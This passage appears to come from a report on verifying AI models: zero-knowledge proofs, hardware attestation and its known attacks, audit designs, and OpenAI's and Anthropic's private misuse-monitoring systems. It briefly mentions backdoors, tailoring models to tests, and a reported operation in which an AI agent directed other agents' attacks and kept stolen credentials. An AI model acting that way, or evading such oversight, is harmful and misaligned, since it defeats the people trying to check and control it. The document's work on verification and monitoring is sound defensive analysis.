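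This last step uses a lookup argument, a proof that a hidden number appears in a public table. Other awkward functions work similarly, using a table of 65,536 inputs and their outputs. The prover shows that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

Softmax needs many such lookups. It turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one by replacing each score x with e^x and dividing by the total. Yunxiao Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, computes softmax with whole numbers in ZK-DeepSeek, a provable version of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. The method subtracts the largest score from every score, rewrites e^x as a power of two and splits the exponent into whole and fractional parts. For example, to find 2^−2.5, it looks up 2^−0.5 (about 0.707) and halves it twice to get about 0.177.

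Attention applies softmax to scores for pairs of tokens, separately in each of its parallel parts, called heads. With 512 tokens and 32 heads, that is about 8.4 million exponentials per layer. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *zkLLMPoT* that softmax took 56–64% of the proving time for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The main matrix products with the weights took only 4 to 6 of the 41 to 59 seconds.

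Rounding also means that the proof covers a slightly different model from the original. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and provable versions of reward models, which score other models' answers and are used in training them. Given 200 pairs of answers in each of 12 settings, the two versions agreed on which answer was better 93.5% to 99% of the time, and agreement tended to fall as the text got longer. NanoZK's finer lookup tables had almost no effect on how well models with up to 1.1 billion parameters predicted text. The bank's auditor should therefore test the provable version of the agent, because the proofs apply to that version.

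### How fast the systems are

The table includes two older systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, with figures that Zhaohui Wang takes from the papers describing them.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time | Hardware | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | GPT-2 scale | 15.8 s | 126 KB | – | A100 graphics processor | Second-hand |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 21.8 s | 101 KB | – | 32-thread CPU | Second-hand |
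| NanoZK | GPT-2 Small, 124 million | about 14 min, or 2 min on 12 graphics processors | about 83 KB | about 6 min, or 30 s with 12 threads | Hypothetical graphics processors for proving, CPU for checking | Extrapolated |
| ZK-DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 57 hours for one matrix product | 32–36 KB | 0.3 s | Desktop workstation | Separate components only |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s | 17–20 MB | under 0.5 s | A100 | Sum of component benchmarks, partly interpolated |
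| VRMaaS | Reward models, 1–8 billion | 50–206 s | 29–56 KB for the optional public check | 1.9–5.1 s | A100 | Complete proofs, measured |

These figures are not directly comparable, because the machines, models and text lengths differ. Wang also gives a time of 15 minutes for zkLLM, presumably for a much larger model, since zkLLM can handle models with 13 billion parameters.

The NanoZK figures are projections. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers per token, where one layer took 94 seconds on a CPU. At a width of 256, a complete layer needed more than the machine's 64 GB of memory. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768, and the estimate for it assumes a graphics processor would speed up the main cryptographic operation 15 to 30 times.

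ZK-DeepSeek is furthest from practical use. The 57 hours were for proving a single multiplication, of numbers representing 24 tokens by one weight matrix. The vendor could reuse the proofs about the weights, which took about 95% of that time, but each new input would still take around two and a half hours. The attention part of a single layer has eleven such products, of various sizes, and a softmax that took another 11 hours to prove. Yunxiao Wang expects a version for graphics processors to be faster by several orders of magnitude. Until someone builds it, the paper's conclusion that verifiable AI is "already within reach" is too optimistic for a model of this size.

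The VRMaaS measurements are the best evidence in the table because they cover complete proofs for models with billions of parameters. For the largest model, proving 512 tokens took 206 seconds, of which 10% went on proving the arithmetic and 75% on tying the weights to their commitment. For texts of 1,024 tokens, this last stage took 3,802 seconds in an earlier version of the system and now takes 198. Proving times are evidently falling fast, although Liao and colleagues warn that the two versions ran under different conditions.

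At 206 seconds each, proofs for 20,000 invoices a day would require 48 A100s running around the clock, even for a model far smaller than the leading ones. The bank could ask for fewer proofs. The vendor would commit to all of the day's answers, and the bank would then pick 200 at random for the vendor to prove, which would take one A100 about 11 and a half hours. If the vendor had cheated on 1% of the answers, the bank would have an 87% chance of catching it, though it could still miss a single large theft. If the bank trusts the chip's maker, it could use hardware attestation instead, which is much faster.

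### Tying a proof to the right request

A valid proof can still be attached to the wrong payment. Liao and colleagues tried eight kinds of tampering on an ordinary inference proof for each of two small models. The proof system caught changes to the proof and to the output but missed the other six, which included replaying an old proof, attaching it to a different request and naming a different model. If the bank's ledger accepted such proofs, the vendor could use Tuesday's proof to support Wednesday's payment.

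VRMaaS prevents this by having the verifier also check the request, including hashes of the prompt and response and a number used only once. A reduced version rejected all eight kinds of tampering, and the full system rejected every altered proof in tests on larger models.

The proof begins after the software has converted the text into numbers, so a dishonest provider could attach the bank's request number to numbers made from a different invoice. To prevent this, the bank would have to do the conversion itself or have someone check it. The auditor also sees some values calculated from the weights, so this version does not hide everything about the weights.

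### Proofs of training and fine-tuning

The bank also wants to know whether the vendor trained the agent on the data it declares. Proving this is harder than proving inference, because training repeats a longer calculation many times. The prover has to cover all three stages of each training step, in which the software runs the model on some examples, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affected the error, and adjusts the weights slightly.

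zkLoRA does this for a cheap kind of fine-tuning called LoRA. Instead of changing a large weight matrix, LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two thin matrices of width 8 have about 65,000 adjustable weights in place of 16.8 million. Liao and colleagues proved single training steps on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each proof took 122 to 249 seconds on an A100 and under 4 seconds to check, but making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds.

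Those times are for one training example. If the vendor fine-tuned the smallest of these models on 10,000 of the bank's invoices, one at a time, the proofs and commitments would take about 32 days. That might be acceptable as a one-off job for a model the bank plans to use for years. But Liang and colleagues consider it impractical, with current techniques, to prove every step of training a large language model from scratch. They cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for an image network with just 10 million weights.

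Their own system, zkLLMPoT, avoids the problem by proving only how well the finished model does on a test, not how it was trained, although its name stands for a proof of training. The trainer and the auditor agree on a scoring rule, and the trainer commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses the test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Because the trainer commits to the weights before seeing the texts, it can't use the trick, described earlier, of tailoring a model to known test data.

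The computation needed for such a proof does not depend on how long the training took. The published time of 41 seconds is for a single text of 512 tokens, and is the sum of benchmarks of separate operations on made-up numbers. At that rate, proving a score on 3,000 texts would take about 34 hours. The proof makes the score trustworthy, but the auditor still has to rely on statistics, such as the rule of three, to predict what the model will do with other texts. The vendor could also train its next model on the texts used in the audit, so the auditor would need new ones.

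### What else may have shaped the model

Even if the vendor proves that it fine-tuned the agent by the agreed procedure on a committed dataset, the proof does not rule out that other banks' records influenced the agent.

The most important gap is that zkLoRA starts from an existing model and does not cover how that model was trained. The proof would be just as valid if the model had already learned from another bank's records or contained a backdoor. The dataset may also carry outside influence, for example if its invoices were generated by another language model that learned from real ones. A commitment fixes the files but does not show where they came from.

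The vendor's choices can also bring in outside information. The vendor might fine-tune 100 versions, test them all on a rival bank's invoices and keep the best. A proof for the chosen version would not cover the other 99 or the test. The rival's data would have affected only which of the 100 versions was kept, which limits its influence, but a claim that the agent was shaped only by the training data in the proof would still be false. The vendor could also choose the random numbers used in training, which is how the hidden backdoors described earlier are inserted.

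A proof that rules out other influences would have to begin with random weights from a source the vendor cannot control and cover every training step. Someone would also have to establish where every record in the dataset came from and how the vendor chose its settings. Some of these are facts about people and files, so cryptography can record claims about them but cannot show that the claims are true.

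The bank could more easily show that a dataset was used in training than that it affected the model. A vendor could train on the bank's approved examples but set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, so low that the examples had almost no effect. The bank should ask for the proof to cover the training settings, and should also test the trained model.

### Running the model again

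A much simpler check is to repeat the computation. The vendor gives an auditor the weights in confidence and commits to the scores behind each answer. The auditor reruns a random sample of requests on its own machines and compares the scores. Each check takes about as much computation as the original request, with no cryptographic overhead.

If the vendor uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 reruns has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The bank would have needed around 10 million test invoices to notice the same switch by counting wrong payments. Reruns need far fewer samples because a different model nearly always gives different scores, even when it reaches the same answer.

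Even the right model may give slightly different scores, because different chips round numbers differently. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its output may then differ. The auditor can reduce this problem by feeding the vendor's recorded text to the model and comparing the scores at each token, with some tolerance. But a vendor could then make any change that keeps the scores within the tolerance, such as compressing the weights slightly.

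The problem is worse for training, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, and small differences can grow over thousands of steps. Liang and colleagues cite work by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh that controls these hardware differences well enough for an auditor to replay training. They object that methods of this kind either expose the trainer's private weights and data or require as much computing power as the original training. A model that used only whole numbers would avoid the rounding problem, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. But converting a model to whole numbers can make it much larger. ZK-DeepSeek's whole-number version takes up 2.5 terabytes, compared with 680 gigabytes for the original.

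An auditor can save work by checking only a random sample of the training steps. If the vendor tampered with 10% of the steps, 100 checks would almost certainly catch the tampering. If the vendor tampered with one step in 10,000, 100 checks would miss it 99% of the time. Sampling is therefore little help against a vendor that can plant what it wants in a few steps.

### Certificates for an agent's actions

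A bank may care less about which model chose a payment than about whether the payment follows the rules. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, June 2026) proposes that agents attach to each important action a proof that it follows the rules. The receiving system would check the proof before carrying out the action, and would not need to trust the agent or know how it works.

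The method turns a rule into a formula that equals zero when the rule holds and is positive when it does not. "These two numbers are equal" becomes the square of their difference. To require two conditions together, Gabbay adds their formulas, because a sum of numbers that are never negative is zero only if all of them are. To require at least one of two conditions, Gabbay multiplies them. Suppose the bank has ordered goods for £900, and accounts 11 and 42 are approved. The rule that the amount must match the order and the account must be approved becomes

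(amount − 900)² + (account − 11)² × (account − 42)².

A payment of £900 to account 42 gives zero. The same payment to account 43 gives 32² × 1² = 1,024, so the rule fails.

This works for ordinary numbers, but in a finite field a sum of squares can be zero even when the numbers being squared are not. In the field of five elements, 1² + 2² is 0, so a rule could appear to hold when two of its conditions are broken. Gabbay uses the formulas to explain the idea and suggests using proof systems built for whole numbers, or a compiler that encodes the rules differently.

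A certificate would include the proof and name the rule, the action, the public data needed for the check, and the approved key and settings for the proof system. The proof shows only that some private data exist which, together with the public data, satisfy the rule. If the purchase order is private and nothing ties it to the bank's records, the agent can invent an order that matches a fraudulent invoice. The public data should therefore include a commitment to the real order, made before the invoice arrived.

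The bank has little use for a certificate about its own list of approved accounts, because its ledger can check the list directly. Certificates would be more useful when the receiver is not allowed to see the evidence. For example, the bank could prove to a partner bank that a payment was within a client's credit limit without revealing the limit.

Gabbay's paper is a proposal, with no working system or measurements of overhead. Gabbay acknowledges that a valid certificate does not show that the compiler is free of bugs or that the rule captures safety, law or ethics. Gabbay writes that this gap "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone". For example, an agent that paid the £900 invoice twice would have a valid certificate both times.

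## What does secure hardware attest, and what must still be trusted?

Hardware attestation is an alternative to zero-knowledge proofs that requires less computation. It can also hide the bank's invoices from the vendor while the vendor's own servers process them.

### From measurement to signature

The procedure has four steps.

1. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. It combines each hash with the earlier ones in a protected register, so the final value depends on every piece and on the loading order. Engineers call this value the measurement.
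2. The trusted execution environment creates a new pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key and puts the public key in a statement with the measurement. The chip signs the statement with a secret key of its own, which a chain of certificates links to the manufacturer.
3. The bank checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with a published value.
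4. If both checks succeed, the bank encrypts the invoice with the public key from the statement and sends it.

Without the public key in the statement, the vendor could show the bank a genuine statement from one machine and read the invoices on another. The statement should also contain a random number chosen by the bank, so that the vendor can't reuse an old statement.

Intel's TDX applies this procedure to a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares hardware with others. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, a TDX module takes the measurements, special registers store them, and a component called a quoting enclave signs them. Google Cloud also offers to compare the evidence with approved values for customers. A bank that accepts must also trust Google's comparison.

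### What the measurement is compared with

A matching measurement shows only that the machine loaded the software the vendor listed. The bank still needs to know what that software does.

Reproducible builds help with this. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the published source code with the stated tools gets exactly the same file. The bank's engineers can then read the source, compile it, and check that the measurement matches. Ordinary builds often differ for trivial reasons, such as a date the compiler writes into the file. Reproducible builds don't defeat Thompson's attack by themselves, because everyone who uses the same corrupted compiler gets the same corrupted file.

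The bank also needs a public log that the vendor can add to but not delete from. Otherwise, the vendor could publish clean software for most customers and give the bank a different version with its own published value, and every signature would still be valid. The log doesn't stop the vendor from listing a malicious version, but it leaves a permanent record that others can find if they look.

Nobody can rebuild a model's weights by compiling source code, so the log can hold only a hash of the weights. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the auditor tested.

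### An audit between parties who distrust each other

*Attestable Audits*, by researchers at the University of Cambridge, applies this procedure to safety testing. The model's provider wants to keep its weights secret. The auditor shares its test code and questions only with the regulator, so that the provider can't prepare for them. The user wants to keep prompts private. The design lets each of them send secrets to an environment that the others can check, in three steps:

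1. The provider can load its model into an environment that compresses it by storing each weight in fewer bits. The environment publishes signed hashes of both versions, as evidence that one came from the other. This step is optional.
2. The provider and the auditor check the attestation of a new environment, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The environment runs the test in a sandbox, which stops either party's code from interfering with the rest of the system. It releases one overall result, and a public log records this with hashes of the model and the test.
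3. A third environment serves the user. It fetches the audit record and shuts down if the model it receives has the wrong hash. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

A user who receives a harmful answer can show that statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. The design also prevents honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model.

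The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions; XSum, which asks for short summaries; and ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model without an enclave on two machines, and the uncompressed model on a GPU.

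| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost of running the model on a CPU, mainly because it needed a larger machine. *Attestable Audits* gives the total cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but by its own prices, that is the ratio for the CPU without an enclave. The ratio with the enclave is about 48. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 100-token answer takes nearly a minute.

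The researchers acknowledge that everyone must still trust the hardware's maker, here Amazon, and that the enclave's memory was too small for large models. They also acknowledge that a user could still try to extract information about the weights with carefully chosen prompts, and that the published protocols omit details a real system would need, such as how to prevent someone from replaying old messages.

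Compression creates another problem, because the compressed model may behave differently from the full one. The attestation shows only that the compressed model came from the full one, yet the researchers suggest that a provider could deploy the full model based on an audit of the compressed one. The full model on the GPU scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU, though it also used a different context size. The bank should insist that the deployed weights have the same hash as the audited ones.

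### An attested score is still a benchmark score

An attestation is useful because it can show that the vendor did not invent a score, but it doesn't make the test any better. The prototype produced 12 toxic replies in 500, so the true rate for similar messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2% to 4.2%. The toxicity figures in the table therefore do not show that any version of the model is safer than another. A second model decided which replies were toxic, and the attestation would be just as valid if that model had judged them badly.

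The score can also depend on a small choice in the test code. MMLU accuracy in the enclave was 51.4% when the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong, and 57.4% when they left those answers out. An auditor could honestly attest either figure, so the bank needs to know how the auditor scores unreadable answers as well as which program ran.

The prototype's benchmarks were public, so a provider could have tailored its model to them, as in the attack by Luck and colleagues. Secret questions would prevent that, but the model might still recognise the test.

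### What confidential computing costs on large GPUs

*Attestable Audits* estimated that the overhead of a production version on GPUs might be as small as fivefold. Later measurements suggest that the hardware protection itself adds far less overhead. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) at ETH Zurich measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100, and the loss shrank with larger batches and inputs.

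The most detailed figures for systems with several GPUs come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which probably benefits if the performance overhead looks small, but their method is good and they also report some very unflattering results. They ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off, using up to eight of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs.

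| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| One GPU, patched software | usually under 1% |
| Four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model | about 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, same model | about 3–4% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Most of the performance loss comes from communication. Each time the main processor sends a GPU a piece of work, the encrypted channel adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, the software sent work about 185 times for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Better software reduces this delay by sending the work in larger bundles. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs also uses 10–18% of its bandwidth, which no software patch can recover.

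The bank's loss may fall at the high end of the range. With eight GPUs and an input of about 1,000 tokens, the loss was about 1% when the model wrote 2,048 tokens but 14.4% when it wrote only 256. A payment instruction is short, so the bank's loss should be closer to the higher figure unless the agent writes long notes first. An agent small enough to run on one GPU would avoid most of the loss.

Confidential computing may also slow down switching between models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites work by Martinez Ibarra and colleagues, who found that models loaded faster without it. This fits with Asad and Grunseid's finding that copying data to a GPU was about 15 times slower with the protection on. The delay would have little effect on a bank that keeps one model loaded all day.

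Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection works. *EnclaveX* (2026) partly addresses the question of timing. Its extra attestation layer did not slow an 8-billion-parameter model compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine.

### What the bank still has to trust

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of this technology, lists the assumptions behind it. For the bank, the main ones are these:

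- The manufacturer did not build a backdoor into the chip, and its certificate service hands out genuine certificates.
- The firmware, the low-level software on the chip's security processor, has no flaw that an attacker can exploit.
- The manufacturer keeps its root keys secret. A thief who had them could sign statements for machines that do not exist.
- Whoever has physical custody of the machine does not attack the hardware.

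Outsiders have little means of checking some of what must still be trusted. The security firm CENSUS evaluated confidential GPUs in *challenging the boundaries of cc* and found that attestation generally worked as expected. But it could not independently verify the firmware on which everything else depends, and it objected that the signing process concentrates trust in the vendors.

The bank also has to trust the attested program, which may be full of bugs. If the agent's software writes invoices to an unencrypted disk, the hardware will not protect them there.

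### Attacks on the hardware

Two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, showed that physical custody of the server matters. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both use a device placed between the server's memory modules and their slots. The attacks work because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address identically under the same key.

Suppose an encrypted field can contain only "approved" or "rejected". Someone who watches the memory sees one of two scrambled values, and needs to learn only once which is which. TEE.fail works out secrets from patterns of this general kind. Battering RAM extracts secrets by making several memory addresses point to the same physical location.

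These attacks undermine one claim in *Attestable Audits*, that memory encryption is a defence against physical attackers. Its prototype ran on Amazon's technology, but the paper names Intel's and AMD's as suitable alternatives. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail extracted a complete certification key from Intel TDX and again made it possible to attack AMD's SEV-SNP through its encrypted memory.

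*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* presents a third attack, which needs only software, so restricting physical access to the data centre would not prevent it. The researchers took control of the security processor in AMD's EPYC Milan server chips and extracted the root secret behind its attestation keys. Someone with that secret could presumably sign false statements, including a claim that the chip has the latest security updates.

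Manufacturers have only partly addressed these problems. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports that AMD has introduced mitigations for some of the weaknesses in memory protection. AMD can also point out that SEV-SNP's stated assumptions exclude physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* explains that a full fix for the repeating encryption would require changes to the processor's encryption engine, so a software update can't provide it. Intel's SGX for consumer computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write, so a better design is possible.

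The vendor that the bank wants to check may also have possession of the machine. *TEE Anchor* notes that servers in a large cloud provider's guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. The bank could therefore require the vendor to rent such servers. But an ordinary attestation does not show which building a chip is in, so the bank would also need the cloud provider to confirm that it owns the machine.

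### Attestation or a zero-knowledge proof?

The two methods have very different costs and risks.

| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Usually a few per cent more computing time | Often minutes per answer, even for small models |
| Main assumptions | An honest manufacturer, sound firmware, secret keys, safe custody | Hard mathematical problems, a correct translation of the model into equations |
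| Can the vendor read the invoice? | No, if the protection holds | Yes, unless the vendor also computes on encrypted data |
| What a failure allows | False statements, and theft of the weights and invoices | False statements if soundness fails, or leaked weights if secrecy fails |

A failure of attestation is worse for privacy because the secure environment holds everyone's secrets. An attacker who breaks into it could take the vendor's weights, the auditor's questions and the bank's invoices together, whereas with a zero-knowledge proof the weights never leave the vendor.

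*Attestable Audits* suggests running an audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which to trust. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. If two technologies each have an independent 5% chance of being broken, the chance that both are broken is 0.25%, but the chance that at least one is broken is nearly 10%. The vendor would probably dislike this arrangement more than the bank would.

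Attestation is the sensible default for 20,000 routine invoices a day. The bank could also ask for a zero-knowledge proof for its few largest payments, where an attacker would gain enough from a forged statement to justify an expensive attack.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Millions of people can already use such a system without knowing anything about attestation. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Before sending a request, the device checks the server's attestation against a public log. This part of the design most impressed Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, who quoted Apple's promise that devices would send data only to servers that could attest to "running publicly listed software".

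According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outsiders can inspect the log, download the programs in each release and run them in a virtual machine on a Mac. They can also change the software to see how it responds. Apple has published the source code of some important components, including the one that creates and checks attestations. Researchers have to analyse the rest as compiled programs, which is much harder than reading source code. Apple offers rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws.

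In Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a researcher describes using the virtual machine to find a flaw in the software that sets up a server as it starts. With control of the server's configuration, he could write files with full system privileges and redirect records about AI requests to his own machine. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, identifies him as Drinor Selmanaj, Sentry's founder, and reports that Apple paid him $150,000.

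The flaw was in Apple's genuine software, so checking that a server had loaded that software would not have revealed it. Publishing the software helped someone find the flaw, which supports Apple's decision to let outsiders inspect its code, but users still depend on the quality of that code.

Apple also commissions audits. In a report published by Apple (2026), Ernst & Young examined the company's statement about its controls over the system that provisions these servers, from May 2025 to April 2026. Such an audit is evidence about how Apple runs the system and can cover procedures that a researcher with a Mac can't see. It does not rule out programming errors.

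On 8 June 2026, Apple said it would also run some requests on Google's servers, which complicates physical custody (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). These servers use Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions against the weaknesses above. Apple keeps a permanent, checkable record of every Google machine in the system, which should make it hard to slip in a machine from elsewhere. For parts that could leak users' data, the software attestation also depends on at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key should not be enough to forge it.

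Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview. It also promised researchers access to live servers in a research mode, which would let them check more than they can with a copy on a Mac.

Even then, most of what outsiders could verify concerns privacy. The virtual machine runs demonstration models, so it is a poor way to judge the answers users get from the real ones. Apple's design also requires a server to keep no user data after it finishes a request. This protects users because no stored conversations remain for someone to steal or legally demand. But it also means Apple cannot search past conversations for misuse, so any check on a request's content must happen while the server is handling it.

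## Can misuse be detected without reading people's conversations?

Apple's servers cannot compare today's request with last week's, because they keep neither. OpenAI and Anthropic want to make such comparisons for their business customers without letting their own staff read the conversations. How private this is depends on whom the customer wants to keep out. The bank might worry about four kinds of reader:

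- The staff of the company that runs the model might open an invoice while reviewing an alert.
- That company's machines hold the text while the model works on it, so an intruder, or an engineer who alters the software, could copy it.
- The bank's own managers might read what an employee asked the agent, such as how to report a superior for fraud.
- A court or government might demand the records from whoever holds them.

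Both companies' systems mainly keep out the provider's staff.

### Two systems for business customers

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. In both, the provider's software reads many conversations together and looks for patterns that no single request would show. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's threat report, an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

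| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | On the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's in an option under development | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, including for text stored with OpenAI | The customer, if it chooses to |
| What the software reads | Related requests and answers | A rolling window of requests and answers |
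| What the provider's staff learn | The category and severity of an alert | That there is an alert, plus monitoring metadata |
| Who reviews the text | The customer | The customer's security team, which reports back to Anthropic |

In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told CBINEWS that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

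Anthropic still requires conversations with its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, but in the customer's cloud account, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for those models, told Metz that the cloud service would run Anthropic's software in "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored text. Anthropic had said in September that alerts would go directly to the customer. Turow added that Anthropic also gets an alert, without the text that triggered it. The customer's alert, called a Safety Case, lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the reference numbers of the flagged transcripts, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

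Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a buyer should check which ones are switched on. If a bank chose only customer-owned storage, Anthropic's staff could presumably still review its alerts. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards, so the bank also has to trust that company's staff and software.

The "customer" may also be the vendor rather than the bank. If the vendor built the payments agent on Claude, the vendor buys access to the model, so by default the bank's invoices would be stored in the vendor's cloud account and the alerts would go to its security team. Anthropic says it is working to support products that other companies build on its models. Meanwhile, the bank could ask for the storage and keys to be in its own name.

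Anthropic has a good reason for handing review to the customer. Many firms must restrict who sees legal advice or unpublished financial information, and their own reviewers already have clearance. But this doesn't protect the clerk who asked how to report a superior, since the reviewer works for the same employer. The customer must also pay staff to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

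Customer review works best when the customer is a victim, for example when a criminal has stolen an employee's login or an agent has exceeded its instructions. If the customer is the attacker, its own team reviews the alert and can report that nothing is wrong. The provider can still close the account, but its only evidence would be a category and perhaps a severity score.

### What outsiders can check

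Anthropic opened a public beta of its system to eligible customers on 23 November, after private testing by Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe. OpenAI had promised to begin its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The Russian trade report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) says the rollout began that month, but OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed this. The white paper does not appear to have come out by late November.

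Almost everything known about Private Safety Processing comes from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* observed in August that, without the paper, nobody else could check the claim that the system traces patterns while no one at OpenAI reads the text. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of the customer's keys. But its software must have access to readable text, and OpenAI has not explained publicly what would stop an engineer from changing that software to save a copy.

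A customer can check somewhat more than an outsider. With Anthropic's system, the customer can see what is in its own storage, and its key records should show when the scanner decrypts something. The customer can't see whether anyone has deleted the temporary copies made before the text reached that storage. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" covers logs, metadata, telemetry and safety signals, and which countries' authorities can reach the servers.

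"Zero" means the provider keeps nothing, but the customer may now keep a month of conversations. This hardly matters for the bank, which keeps its invoices anyway. A law firm that wanted no record at all is worse off than before, because a thief or an opposing litigant could now try to get the firm's copy.

### Classification inside sealed hardware

Moving the storage is not enough to keep text from the provider's machines. On 25 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that a small group of business customers was testing Private Inference, which runs the model in the kind of attested environment described earlier (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). OpenAI has not set a date for general release.

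A classifier can run in the same environment. The customer's device checks the attestation, then sends an encrypted prompt. The model writes its answer, and the classifier reads the prompt and answer along with a stored history of earlier requests. The environment encrypts the answer for the customer and the updated history for storage, and only an alert leaves in a form the provider can read. On recent graphics processors, the hardware protection usually slows processing by a few per cent, and the classifier adds its own computation. For a customer willing to trust the chip's maker, this method has by far the least overhead of any way to hide text from the machine's operator.

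The key to the stored history should go only to approved software, but the provider will want to update that software, and somebody has to decide whether the new version may have the key. If the provider decides alone, it can approve a version that copies the whole history. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the team that builds OpenAI's privacy infrastructure, lists software updates among the challenges of such designs, along with trust boundaries, appeals and incidents. Tetali calls this an open area of exploration.

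Incidents are especially hard to investigate without reading conversations. Investigators needed about 1,300 transcripts to work out what the agents had done in the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had belonged to a customer with sealed storage, OpenAI would have known little more than the type of alert until the customer agreed to share the transcripts.

### Classification on encrypted text

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the chip. In multi-party computation, several servers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the data. Suppose a simple classifier scores a message by doubling its first feature and adding its second. For features of 3 and 5, the score should be 11. The customer splits each feature at random into two parts that add up to it, with sums wrapping around at 100, so that 3 becomes 60 and 43, and 5 becomes 20 and 85. The first server gets 60 and 20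 and computes 2 × 60 + 20 = 140, which wraps to 40. The second gets 43 and 85 and computes 2 × 43 + 85 = 171, which wraps to 71. Adding 40 and 71 gives 111, which wraps to 11. Neither server learns anything about the features, as long as the two don't share what they received.

Homomorphic encryption does a similar job with one server. The customer encrypts the message, the server adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the customer decrypts the result. As with zero-knowledge proofs, sums and products take fairly little computation, while comparisons and functions such as softmax take a lot.

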